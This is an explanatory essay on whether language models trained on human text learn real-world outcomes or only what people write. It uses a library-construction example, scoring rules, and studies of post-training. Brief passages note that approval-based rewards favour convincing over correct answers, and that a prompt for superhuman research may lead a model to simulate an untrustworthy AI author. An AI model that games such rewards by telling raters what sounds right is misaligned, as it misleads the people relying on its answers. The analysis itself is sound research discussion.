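# Training language models on human text and real-world outcomes: does the model learn the world or what people say about it?

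## Human text, outcome data and the question they raise

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, most of it by people, and it learns what people tend to write. That is usually a decent guide to what is true, but it is sometimes a poor one because people repeat one another's mistakes and are hopeful about their own plans. One proposed remedy is to add records of real outcomes to the training data, such as how a forecast turned out or whether a program ran.

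Suppose a town council gives such a model the plans for a new library and asks, "Will this building project finish on schedule?" The model could have learned to give the answer people usually write to questions like this. Much of the writing about a building under construction may come from people with a stake in it, who are likely to say yes. Or the model could have learned to report how often comparable projects finish on time, which a clerk could work out by comparing planned and actual dates in a few hundred old files. Where people write about projects more hopefully than the projects turn out, the two answers differ, and a model that is excellent at giving the usual answer can still be useless for the council's purpose.

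### How a model learns from text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write something, it picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and starts again. The probability of a whole response is then a product. In the notation of *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026), where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is a response made of the tokens $z_1, z_2, \ldots$,

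$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(z_t \mid x, z_{<t}).$$

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 as the first token, and then gives a full stop a probability of 0.5, it gives the response "Yes." a probability of 0.3. People mostly use the formula to generate text, but it works just as well on a response fixed in advance, so a researcher can compute how probable a model makes "Yes." without generating it.

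The simplest language models get these probabilities by counting. *Analyzing and Improving Statistical Language Models for Speech Recognition* (1994) describes dividing the number of times one word comes straight after another in the training text by the number of times the earlier word occurs. If "on" occurs 10,000 times and "schedule" follows it 30 times, the estimated probability of "schedule" after "on" is 0.3%. This figure describes the text, and it reflects building sites only through what people wrote about them.

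Modern models use much longer contexts, where counting fails because most long passages occur only once. So developers use a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. At each position in the training text, the network assigns a probability $q$ to the token that came next, and its loss at that position is $-\ln q$. The loss is 0.69 when $q$ is 0.5 and 4.6 when $q$ is 0.01. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss.

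It is worth working out what this rewards. Take all the texts that share a certain beginning, and say that a share $p$ of them continue with "yes" and the rest with "no". A model that gives "yes" the probability $q$ has an average loss of

$$-p \ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q),$$

and setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives $q = p$. The loss is lowest when the model's probability equals the share of texts that continue that way. Whether "yes" is the correct answer appears nowhere in the formula.

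Developers call this long opening stage pretraining. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, described what was by then the usual method, which was to pretrain a model on a large corpus and then fine-tune it. Fine-tuning means continuing the training on a smaller set of examples of one particular task. When those examples are written text, fine-tuning generally keeps the same loss, so it shifts the model's predictions towards whatever the examples contain. Expert answers shift them towards what experts write, while completion records from a planning office shift them towards the dates on which buildings opened.

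In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, the training program assigns it a number (the reward), and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The result depends heavily on where the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from human approval, people compare answers, and developers often train a second model to predict their preferences and use its predictions as the reward. This has made models far more pleasant to use. But a rater reading a fluent explanation of why the library will open in June can't know whether it will, and can reward only how convincing the explanation is. In reinforcement learning from checked results, the reward comes from testing the answer itself. For example, the training program runs code against a set of tests, or waits until June and compares the prediction with whether the library opened.

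### Scoring a probability

A 70% forecast is harder to check than a plain "yes" or "no" because a single outcome can't prove it right or wrong. The usual measure is the Brier score, $(f-o)^2$, where $f$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a 70% forecast of rain, the score is $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ if it rains and $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$ if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's scores are averaged over many questions.

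What makes this a good rule is that it gives the forecaster no reason to shade the number. If 70% is what she really believes, she expects a score of $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$. Announcing 90% in order to sound decisive would bring the expected score to 0.25, and so would retreating to a cautious 50%. In general, for a real probability $p$ and a stated probability $f$, the expected score is

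$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The forecaster cannot change $p(1-p)$, and $(f-p)^2$ is zero only when she reports the probability she believes. A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's real probability gives the best expected score.

Many natural-looking scoring rules are not proper. If the same forecaster is scored by the distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring, an honest forecast of 70% has an expected penalty of 0.42, while a dishonest 100% has a penalty of only 0.30. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has the same fault, which matters for reinforcement learning from checked results. Under such a reward, a model whose best estimate is 70% does best by answering "yes" every time and gains nothing by conveying doubt. Training on real outcomes therefore produces good probabilities only if the developer also picks a rule that rewards them.

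The next-token loss used in pretraining is a proper scoring rule. The derivation above, which ended in $q = p$, proves this for two possible continuations. Pretraining and outcome training can therefore use equally strict rules for scoring probabilities. They differ in what they score, which in pretraining is the next token of a document.

Calibration is the related idea that stated probabilities should match frequencies, so about 70% of the events to which a forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen. A forecast can be calibrated without being very informative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance every day is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21. A second forecaster who can sort the days into two equal halves, one with a 50% chance of rain and the other with 10%, is equally well calibrated, but her forecasts are more useful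 and get a better score of 0.17.

A model can also be perfectly calibrated about how documents continue and still give badly wrong probabilities about libraries. There is some doubt about which of a model's numbers to check, since the "70%" it writes in a sentence may not match the probability it assigns to writing "yes". According to *Express Your Doubts* (2025), a model trained to give its best guess should put most of its output probability on that guess, so the probability of generating the guess will be systematically higher than the probability that it is correct.

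### What counts as outcome data

Outcome data are records of events and measurements, as opposed to records of what someone said or expected. For example, after the date of a forecasting question passes, someone checks what happened and records the answer. Other examples are the reading of a river gauge, the number of recoveries in each arm of a clinical trial, the output of a program and the result of a chess game. As a rough test, a record is outcome data if it would have been different had the world gone differently while everyone's opinions stayed the same.

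The test applies to both words and numbers. "Planned for 1 March, opened 9 October" is a sentence that records an outcome, while the number in "I'd say 80%" expresses an opinion. Outcome data can still be wrong, because gauges drift, clerks mistype, and a program that passes its tests may fail on an input that nobody thought to test. Ordinary training text already contains a fair amount of outcome data, such as league tables and weather logs, so adding more changes the proportions and the coverage.

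News reports are harder to classify. A journalist wrote "The library opened on Tuesday," so the sentence is human text. But the journalist probably wrote it because the library did open on Tuesday, and people who run forecasting questions routinely use such reports to decide how a question came out. It seems reasonable to treat a report as an outcome record with an error rate, as long as we take into account which events get reported. Newspapers have more reason to cover a scandalous delay than an uneventful opening, so a collection of accurate reports could still give a quite inaccurate estimate of how often delays happen.

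A market price is even harder to classify. Suppose a contract pays one dollar if the library opens by June and now trades at 62 cents. Friday's recorded price is a clean outcome for the question "What will this contract trade at on Friday?" For the question about the library, the same price is a summary, possibly a very good one, of what traders expected, weighted by their money. Under the rough test, it counts as human judgment, because the price would not have moved if the builders had secretly fallen behind while the traders' opinions stayed the same. So whether a record counts as outcome data depends on the question it is used to answer. Likewise, a rater's approval of an answer about the library is outcome data when the question is how the rater responded, but it is still only an opinion about the library.

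### Where the question came from

GPT-3, released in 2020, made the gap between imitation and knowledge hard to ignore. One participant in *Is the work on AI alignment relevant to GPT*, an online discussion, described the model as good at producing text that would be unsurprising to find on the internet, and expected larger models to produce even less surprising text. On this view, the model's answer to a question depends on the kind of page the question seems to come from. Lecture slides from Princeton (2022) reproduce an example from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, in which GPT-3 is asked for great investments with no risk at all. After a prompt in the style of a conspiracy theory, it recommended gold, silver and cryptocurrencies. After one in the style of a blog post, it recommended buying a house. Both answers fit the style of the prompt, but all of these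 investments carry risk.

Yet GPT-3 had plainly learned a lot about the world. In *How "honest" is GPT-3?*, written weeks after the model's release, abramdemski (2020) noted that its training rewarded only imitation of humans, and asked how it used the knowledge it had acquired in order to imitate them. It might use that knowledge directly, giving more probability to sentences that fit how the world works, or in some more roundabout way. His test case was puns, which GPT-3 was bad at both making and explaining. He proposed training it further on puns alone and then checking whether its explanations also improved. An improvement would be evidence that both tasks drew on a shared understanding, but he pointed out that it would not show the explanations to be honest, because a system that used its understanding to write whatever people would find plausible would improve too. The writer gwern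 replied with a trial of GPT-3 on other people's puns, and it failed so badly that the question of honesty hardly arose. Puns were too hard for GPT-3, but the experimental design, training on one kind of material and looking for a change in another, can be applied directly to outcome data.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, later raised a more basic difficulty when he asked what GPT-3's objective is on a prompt that was not in its training set. It could be "predict the next word", "predict the next word, supposing this is typical internet text from 2019", or "predict the next word of a random sample from the training data". He thought the last was the most faithful to what OpenAI did, but it leaves undefined how well the model is doing on any prompt from outside that data. One respondent accepted that the model received no training signal on such text, and that we can only describe the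 signal it would have received. Another suggested asking what sort of model the training was likely to produce, instead of looking for a true objective. On either view, the training loss does not determine what the model should do with the council's question about a library that nobody has written about yet. Outcome records leave the same gap, because they cover only the cases that somebody recorded.

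In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, thought GPT-3 might well be able to give better health advice than a stranger on Reddit or Facebook, since it had been trained on a great deal of writing about symptoms and remedies. But it tended to write as though it *were* that stranger. She asked how people who know less than the model could get the best health advice it can give, and how they would tell whether they had got it. She looked mainly to human feedback for an answer, and deliberately set aside tasks like Go, where wins and losses provide an automatic training signal. Health advice is only partly like Go, because whether a patient recovered is often on record, but whether the advice was sensible for that patient usually is not.

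Discussion of her proposal revealed a disagreement about what GPT-3 had learned. Perhaps it had something like an internal picture of medicine, overlaid with the errors of whichever speaker it was imitating. The knowledge would then already be there, and a modest number of outcome records might be enough to train the model to answer from it, even on subjects the records don't cover. Or perhaps it had only a jumble of things people say about illness, with nothing to distinguish sound advice from nonsense. Outcome data could still help by supplying that distinction from outside, but the model would have to learn the facts from the records, and it might improve little on subjects beyond those they cover.

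The two questions are how adding outcome data changes a model's answers and whether those changes extend to questions for which no outcome was recorded. A few thousand completion records would probably improve the answer about the library's opening date. The council might also want to know whether the contractor on its last project cut corners, but nobody recorded whether that happened.

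## What a language model's probabilities describe

Suppose 80% of what people write about building projects says the work will finish on time, but only 35% of projects do. If a council asks whether its library will be finished on time, a model that has learned to match what people write gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8. A model that has learned how often projects finish on time gives it 0.35. A model that has learned to give whichever answer is more likely to be right gives "Yes" a probability near zero, because "No" is right more often. A model that has learned to please raters who like good news may give "Yes" a probability close to 1.

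Each of these models does well at matching its own target distribution, which is the set of probabilities that its training objective rewards it for matching. These targets differ, and it is easy to mistake a probability from one for a probability from another.

### One coin and several correct answers

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, distinguish two targets for a model's probabilities, using the example of a coin that lands heads more often than tails. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time. Someone betting on the coin needs that figure, which Wagner and Abend call the event distribution. For a model completing the sentence "I tossed the coin and it came up", the target is the share of texts that continue with "heads", which they call the completion distribution. That share could be 75% if writers tend to choose "heads" for their examples.

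Suppose the model instead has to guess a toss that nobody has looked at, and each guess is marked right or wrong. When only right answers are rewarded, the model does best by always giving the likelier one. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, always guessing heads is right 60% of the time, whereas guessing heads on 60% of occasions is right only $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$ of the time. The resulting target, called the response distribution, puts all the probability on heads. Even a perfect response distribution shows only which side the coin favours.

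The completion and event distributions coincide only under a strict condition: the text has to come from people who saw the outcome and always reported it faithfully. Ordinary writing breaks this condition even when nobody lies. Wagner and Abend cite work showing that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom bother to mention that a banana is yellow. There is also a bookkeeping problem, since "Heads" and "The coin landed on heads" are different strings that describe the same event. To get a probability for an event $y$, one has to add up the probabilities of all the strings $w$ that describe it:

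$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{w\,:\,\phi(w)=y} p(w \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $\phi$ maps each string to the event it describes. This removes the effect of wording, but the total is still the probability that the text reports heads.

Small changes to a prompt can change what a model's probabilities should describe. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a probability that matches how often it comes next in real text. If the prompt quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to come next, the model should give "are" a probability near 1, provided "are" is the most common continuation. Wagner and Abend argue that even an ideal model would show this difference, which some researchers have treated as a fault. For the same reason, they are not surprised that models look worse calibrated after training to follow instructions.

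They think asking a model to state the probability in words is the only common method that targets the event distribution. But the model then has to work out a distribution that differs from the one in its training text, and models vary widely in how well they do this.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) asked models for a coin flip in 50 different wordings, and every model favored heads. When the prompt stated the coin's bias, models without instruction training mostly still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, whatever the stated bias was. These probabilities seem to reflect how such text usually continues rather than the coin's stated bias.

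*BayesBench* (2026) showed models 100 coin flips one at a time and had them predict the next flip after each. It compared their predictions with the correct estimate for someone who starts out thinking every bias equally likely. After 15 heads in 20 flips, for example, that estimate is 16/22, or about 73%. Larger models often gave predictions much closer to 0 or 1, which *BayesBench* counts as overconfidence. Under Wagner and Abend's analysis, such predictions might also be sensible answers to the question, since anyone who has to call the next flip after 15 heads in 20 should call heads. The setup can't distinguish overconfidence from a sensible guess, because it uses one number as both the model's guess about the next flip and its estimate of the chance of heads.

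### The training data as a camera

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) describe how the world affects the completion distribution. They start with a model that learns to predict the pictures from a camera pointed at a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the lens so that the pictures look the same, the model could predict them perfectly without its predictions revealing whether the diamond was there. For a language model, the "camera" is the whole procedure that turns the world into training data. People notice things and write some of them down, some of that ends up on the internet, and a developer collects it, filters it and splits it into tokens.

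On this account, the model infers what the world is probably like from the text so far, and then predicts what the camera would show next. With $s$ for a possible state of the world, $o$ for the text so far and $o'$ for the continuation, this amounts to

$$p(o' \mid o) = \sum_s p(s \mid o)\, p(o' \mid s, o).$$

The first factor describes the world, and the second describes how people write about it. A model can estimate the first accurately and still produce the hopeful answer. Suppose it has correctly inferred that the library has a 35% chance of finishing on time. If writers describe all punctual projects and 70% of late ones as "on schedule", the model should predict "on schedule" with probability $0.35 + 0.65 \times 0.7$, or about 80%.

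Whether predicting text forces a model to build such a picture of the world is a separate question. Hubinger and colleagues treat the idea that it does as one hypothesis and list others, such as that the model is a loose collection of rules of thumb.

Under this account, a prompt is a condition on what the camera shows, rather than on what is true. Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional. Typing "The library opened on 1 March" conditions the model on that sentence appearing in the data. The sentence may come from a news report, or from a brochure that the council printed in January. One of their examples is an observation of Hubinger moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family, while one with information that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake.

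*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, an earlier post written under Hubinger's mentorship, takes a more optimistic view of prompts. In its example, a prompt introduces the last public broadcast before an asteroid strike, and a powerful model would simulate a world in which the asteroid is coming and work out what the broadcast would contain. The post raises the question of whether training on text leads to a model of the world, or whether the distribution underlying text is fundamentally different. It suggests the difference probably won't matter much, since current models already do useful work despite it. That seems right for subjects people write about accurately, but much less so for the cases below.

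Outcome data fit this picture. Hubinger and colleagues remark that if we can build another camera, we can add what it records to the training data. A file of planned and actual opening dates is such a camera, and it records whether projects open on schedule, which press releases show badly.

### A broken mirror

*If These Walls Could Talk* (2026) describes how Lin and colleagues (2022) asked versions of GPT-3 with between 350 million and 175 billion weights what happens when you break a mirror. The smaller versions replied that the mirror shatters and you can no longer see your reflection. The largest repeated the superstition that it brings bad luck. On all 817 such questions in the TruthfulQA test, the best model was truthful 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were the least truthful, although they were presumably the best at predicting text. To learn the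 event distribution here, someone would have to compare the later misfortunes of people who had and hadn't broken mirrors, which the people who repeat the superstition have not done.

The share of people who say something can be a poor estimate of the probability that it is true. Wagner and Abend give an example, based on a survey of American adults, in which 80% of people say the earth is round, 10% say it is flat and 10% are unsure. A model that matched those shares would tell one user in ten, perhaps confidently, that the earth is flat. The share can also be too low. If each of 101 judges is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time, so 60% would be far too low as a probability. This calculation does not apply to superstitions, because people who believe one mostly got it from one another, so their mistakes are far from independent.

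Newer models do better on this kind of question. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) reports that language models are less likely than humans to endorse myths such as the idea that people are either left-brained or right-brained. The internet contains both the myths and refutations of them, so a model could have learned to favour the refutations in pretraining, or later because raters approved of them.

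Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested versions of language models saved at many points during pretraining. They gave each version a few obviously true or false statements with the correct labels, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris. Each version then had to label common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as a day on Mercury lasting longer than a year there. Performance jumped up and down between versions, even though their scores on ordinary tests were stable. Some versions labelled the statements by what is true and others by what sounds true. The examples fit both rules equally well, because obvious truths also sound true. So a model can know enough to tell what is true from what sounds true and still use the wrong rule, and a few more obvious examples would not correct it.

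### A solution nobody has found

Hubinger and colleagues prompted a version of GPT-3.5 with the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The alignment problem is how to get AI systems to do what people intend. The model wrote that there was unfortunately no single solution, and went on to discuss what a solution might involve. This is quite a good prediction of what such a document would say, since nobody had a solution and a paper with that title would not have contained one.

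Hubinger and colleagues then presented the document as a technical report from ARC, the Alignment Research Center, and the model generated an announcement that the report presented a full solution. The label changed which documents the prompt resembled but gave the model no new knowledge about alignment. They say they don't know whether this second text was the model's best attempt at a solution. Each result was also a single sample from a fine-tuned model, so the pair is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

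Other targets don't help much here. Raters have no known solution to check a proposal against. The event distribution would describe whether the proposed method works, but no record of that exists until somebody tries it.

A request for extraordinary work also changes what the model should infer about the author. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 most likely came from exceptional human players, while one in 2022 almost certainly came from a computer. Similarly, a prompt for research far beyond what people have produced may lead a model to predict what an AI system would write, and that system might not be trustworthy.

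### A textbook from a hundred years ahead

Someone might prompt a language model for an AI alignment textbook written by an expert a century from now, after the problem has been solved. The date is only more text in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to work out what researchers will discover by then. Its training data includes essays that people wrote as if from the future, but no actual textbooks from the future. The most likely source of such a page is therefore somebody writing fiction today.

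Bayes' rule shows why it is hard to write a prompt that gets round this. Let $R$ be the hypothesis that the page is a real future textbook, $F$ the hypothesis that it is present-day fiction and $o$ the prompt. Then

$$\frac{P(R \mid o)}{P(F \mid o)} = \frac{P(o \mid R)}{P(o \mid F)} \times \frac{P(R)}{P(F)}.$$

A better prompt can raise the first ratio on the right, but perhaps not by much, because a careful hoaxer would include the same convincing details. Hubinger and colleagues note, for example, that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would make a great title for an April Fools' post. The second ratio starts out close to zero.

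They also looked for direct evidence, but the results were inconsistent. When they asked a GPT-3.5 model whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic, it often rejected excerpts dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. But it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snowy weather in New York in July. An earlier draft included an example in which a future date appeared to help, but they removed it after deciding that the effect wasn't clearly real. They tentatively conclude that the model treated text about the future as fiction.

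They don't regard the problem as permanent. A model can't determine with certainty when its data collection stopped, so $P(R)$ need not be exactly zero for dates in the near future, and training on reliably dated text might teach it to predict forward in time.

Another approach is to train a model to accept what its prompt states. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, generated about 10,000 false facts and a set of documents that took each one for granted. They trained a model on the documents, with the relevant fact in a marked place at the start of each, and then tested it with new false facts in the same place. On simple questions, the share of answers that relied on the fact without citing the prompt as its source rose from 0.09 to 0.86. The effect was weaker when a user pushed back or when the fact was dated after the end of the model's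 training data. The model tended to attribute these later facts to the prompt, and a textbook from the next century depends on facts of this kind. Even if the training worked completely, the model would write as though the date were true, using only what it already knows about alignment.

### Which target post-training selects

Most people use models that have been through post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) studied how post-training affects a model's predictions of human behaviour. A normative account describes how people should act, and a descriptive one describes how they do act. The researchers compared 120 pairs of models, each consisting of a base model, which had not been post-trained, and an "aligned" model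 that the same developer had made from it.

The main data were 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games. In the bargaining games, two players took turns proposing how to split a sum of money. In the persuasion games, a seller who profited from every sale told a buyer whether a product was good. The negotiation games were about the price of an item, and the repeated matrix games included the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player chooses between cooperating and betraying the other. At each decision, the researchers gave each model the rules and the history of play, and recorded the probability it assigned to each available choice. They compared the models in pairs, and the model whose probabilities correlated better with people's choices won. They left out pairs in which either model gave too little probability to valid choices or both predicted badly.

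| Setting | Base model predicted people better | Aligned model predicted people better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in the games with several rounds. Prompt format doesn't explain this, since base models still won about five to one when both models received the same plain text, and again when both received the aligned model's chat format. Telling the models to predict what a human would do made no difference either. With that instruction, base models won 105 to 3 in bargaining and negotiation.

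Aligned models won in the last two rows of the table and in the first round of bargaining, where they won 61 to 32. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues' explanation is that people making a one-off choice roughly follow the textbook solution, while people with a history of play retaliate, return favours and hold grudges. Results from the one-shot games support this. Human choices there correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, the textbook solution in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Aligned models' predictions correlated with it at 0.41 on average and base models' at 0.28. The pattern is also evidence against the idea that post-training simply damages models, because damaged models should lose everywhere.

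Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, did find that post-training made models worse at predicting people in every domain they examined. Their data came from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. The two studies may disagree partly because they use different measures. Binz and colleagues used log loss, which penalizes overconfidence, whereas a correlation can stay high if a model is overconfident but ranks the cases correctly. Overconfidence can't fully explain the losses, because post-trained models were also less accurate than base models. *SimBench* (2025) reports a related pattern in surveys. Base models matched people's answers more closely than instruction-tuned models did where people disagreed, but less closely where people agreed.

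The standard mathematics of preference training predicts a shift of this sort. Training rewards the model for approved answers and penalises it for moving away from its starting probabilities $\pi_0$. The best model under that objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose people accept a stingy offer 40% of the time, and the starting model predicts this correctly. If raters give acceptance a reward of 1 and refusal 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5, the trained model gives acceptance 83%.

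Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, worked out when this tilt would leave a model matching what people do. If the starting model already matches people, the reward has to be the same for every answer people give. Otherwise, the reward has to equal $\beta \ln(p_H/\pi_0)$ plus a constant for each prompt, where $p_H$ is the probability that a person gives the answer. They found no consistent sign of this relationship in three sets of human preferences.

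They also trained models on answers that people had written and voted on. Models trained with extra weight on the popular answers predicted new human answers less well than models trained with equal weights. Giving extra weight to the unpopular answers or shuffling the weights at random also made predictions worse than equal weighting did. The worse predictions therefore came from weighting the answers unequally, regardless of which ones voters preferred.

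Post-training on human behaviour can also move a model towards that behaviour. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's choices in experiments, predicted people's behaviour better than it did before fine-tuning, even on tasks outside its training set.

The same algebra applies to events if we replace $p_H$ with the probability of the event. In the library example, a model that starts at an overly optimistic 80% ends at the correct 35% only if the reward for "No" exceeds the reward for "Yes" by $2.0\,\beta$. If the gap is smaller, the model's probability for "Yes" stays too high, and if it is larger, the probability falls too low. A rater who has never seen the opening dates cannot know what the gap should be.

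## How much of the world can be learned from text alone

A model that could work out from ordinary writing how building projects turn out would not need completion records in its training data. Council minutes record delays, local papers report openings, and contractors complain about penalty payments. A model that combined these sources might estimate the library's chances without seeing the clerk's file.

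The case that a model can learn enough about the world from text alone depends on four claims. Events in the world cause much of what people write. To predict the writing well, a model has to model those events. In practice, training produces models that do this well enough to be useful. And a model answers questions using what it has learned about the events, even where people usually say something else. There are good arguments for the claims about text and prediction. The claim about answers doesn't follow from them, and the evidence for it is mixed.

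### Predicting a writer can be harder than being one

Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a model trained on human writing can surpass the people who wrote it, because predicting a text can take more ability than producing it. One of his examples is a list in which each line has the product of two prime numbers followed by the primes. Whoever wrote the line "8633, 89, 97" only had to multiply 89 by 97, but a model reading from left to right sees 8633 first and has to factor it. No model is going to manage this with very long numbers, but any progress would still lower the training loss.

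Much ordinary writing is harder to predict than to write. Scientists write the results section of a paper after looking at the data, and a reporter writes "The bridge collapsed" after it has collapsed. Someone guessing those words in advance has to predict the experiment's result or the bridge's collapse. Similarly, making an arithmetic mistake takes no insight, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make requires a good understanding of how that person thinks. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays someone's mistakes convincingly without being prone to them herself.

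Another example is a journalist who reports on a factory fire after visiting the site and speaking to the fire brigade. A model given only her headline has to infer what she found, using what it has learned about factories and fires. She didn't need to be good at guessing the cause of a fire from one line of text, but a model that was good at this would predict her article better. So the training loss can reward a model for understanding the event better than the writer would have from the same information.

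Readers of Yudkowsky's essay disputed how much it proves. One accepted that the training task is prediction but objected that this doesn't establish what the trained network is. Another pointed out that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss a particular system will reach, given its limited size and design. Defenders replied that the essay makes only the narrower point that the loss keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. I see no good answer to that narrower point, and it refutes the idea that human authorship sets a ceiling on a model's ability.

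The argument is still about predicting text, but a council asking about its library wants to know about the building. A model that predicts writers extremely well will reproduce their hopeful statements about libraries even if it has worked out that they are wrong about the building site, just as an actress plays her character's mistake when she knows better.

### Small rewards for distant facts

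The loss may reward knowledge of the world only slightly. Suppose a paper has 5,000 tokens, and one of them reports whether a drug raised or lowered blood pressure. A model that can't predict the result gives "raised" and "lowered" a probability of 0.5 each, and its loss on that token is 0.69. A model that gives one of the words a probability of 0.9, and is right 90% of the time, has an average loss of 0.33. Understanding the drug therefore lowers the loss by about 0.37, or 0.00007 per token over the whole paper. Predicting the author's style slightly better, by just 0.01 per token, would lower the total loss by 50, more than a hundred times as much.

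Hubinger and colleagues think it implausible that a capable model represents only the author of a text, since what people write depends heavily on their surroundings. But they expect diminishing returns, so a model would represent the author's immediate surroundings in some detail and things with less causal connection to the author more coarsely. For a press release about the library, this suggests the model would represent the press office well and the firm supplying the concrete only roughly.

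One reply is that facts remote from one author are close to another author. The concrete firm has its own delivery logs and emails, and training on those would push a model to learn about late deliveries. This reply holds if such documents reach the training data. Companies put press releases online for people to read, but a supplier's delivery logs mostly stay on its own computers.

### What pooling many writers can correct

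A model learns from far more writers than any person could read. It might be able to average out their mistakes, but only if the writers make different ones.

Suppose many people write down how long a library of a certain size takes to build, and the true average is 30 months. Each person's estimate has an individual error, typically 5 months in either direction. They have also all read the same optimistic planning guide, which makes every estimate 6 months too short. If $b$ is the shared error, $\sigma$ the typical individual error and $n$ the number of writers, the typical error of their average is

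$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}.$$

This comes to 7.8 months for one writer, 6.02 for a hundred and 6.00 for ten thousand. Pooling removes almost all the individual error but none of the shared error. If building times for real libraries vary by about 5 months, the average of 25 completion records would typically be within a month of the truth, because $5/\sqrt{25} = 1$.

Pooling helps in chess. *Transcendence* (2024) reports that a model trained to imitate the games of weaker players could sometimes outplay all of them. The paper explains this result using temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable choices. At temperature $T$, each probability is raised to the power $1/T$ and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose that in some position players choose the best move 40% of the time and each of six bad moves 10% of the time. A perfect imitator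 plays the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.25, it plays the best move 98% of the time, because the players' mistakes are spread over different moves. But if 55% of players make the same mistake and 40% find the best move, the same setting cuts the share of best moves to 22%.

TruthfulQA, the test that produced the broken-mirror answers, tests for shared errors. Lin and colleagues called them imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that a model gives because they are common in its training text. Among GPT-3 and its contemporaries, larger models did worse on the test, but newer models do better on popular myths. Popular myths are the easier kind of shared error, since many people have written refutations of them. If nobody had ever compared the optimistic planning guide with the opening dates, it would mislead a model for longer than a popular myth would.

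### What nobody had found out

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that human writing contains only what people have already found out, so it leaves out theorems and scientific breakthroughs still to come. They suggest that a model trained on the thoughts and expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem through spirits, one from 1,000 years ago through God, and one from 300 years ago through Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses and running experiments. A model that can't do the same, they write, will become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

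"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes that AI systems learn mainly from their own interactions with the world rather than from human data, using what it calls grounded rewards. An expert who approves a cake recipe after reading it is judging in advance, while someone who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty is supplying a grounded reward, even though the report is a human opinion. The eater's report meets the rough test for outcome data because it would have been different if the cake had come out badly. The paper also cites AlphaProof, which started with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

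Their thought experiment is most convincing for periods when people wrote down beliefs but few measurements. Later writing often contains evidence against the theories of its own time. By 1911, astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way Newton's theory doesn't explain, and Einstein explained the drift with general relativity in 1915. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity. If it could, it would have used what people had already recorded to learn something nobody yet knew.

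How much a model can learn about the world from text depends more on what people measured and wrote down than on what they believed. The claim that text is enough therefore assumes that text already includes enough data on outcomes. That may be true for planetary orbits, since astronomers have published measurements of them for centuries, and false for the shortcuts contractors take, which often go unrecorded. Reasoning about existing text cannot replace an experiment that nobody has run and whose result could go either way.

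### Predicting the results of experiments

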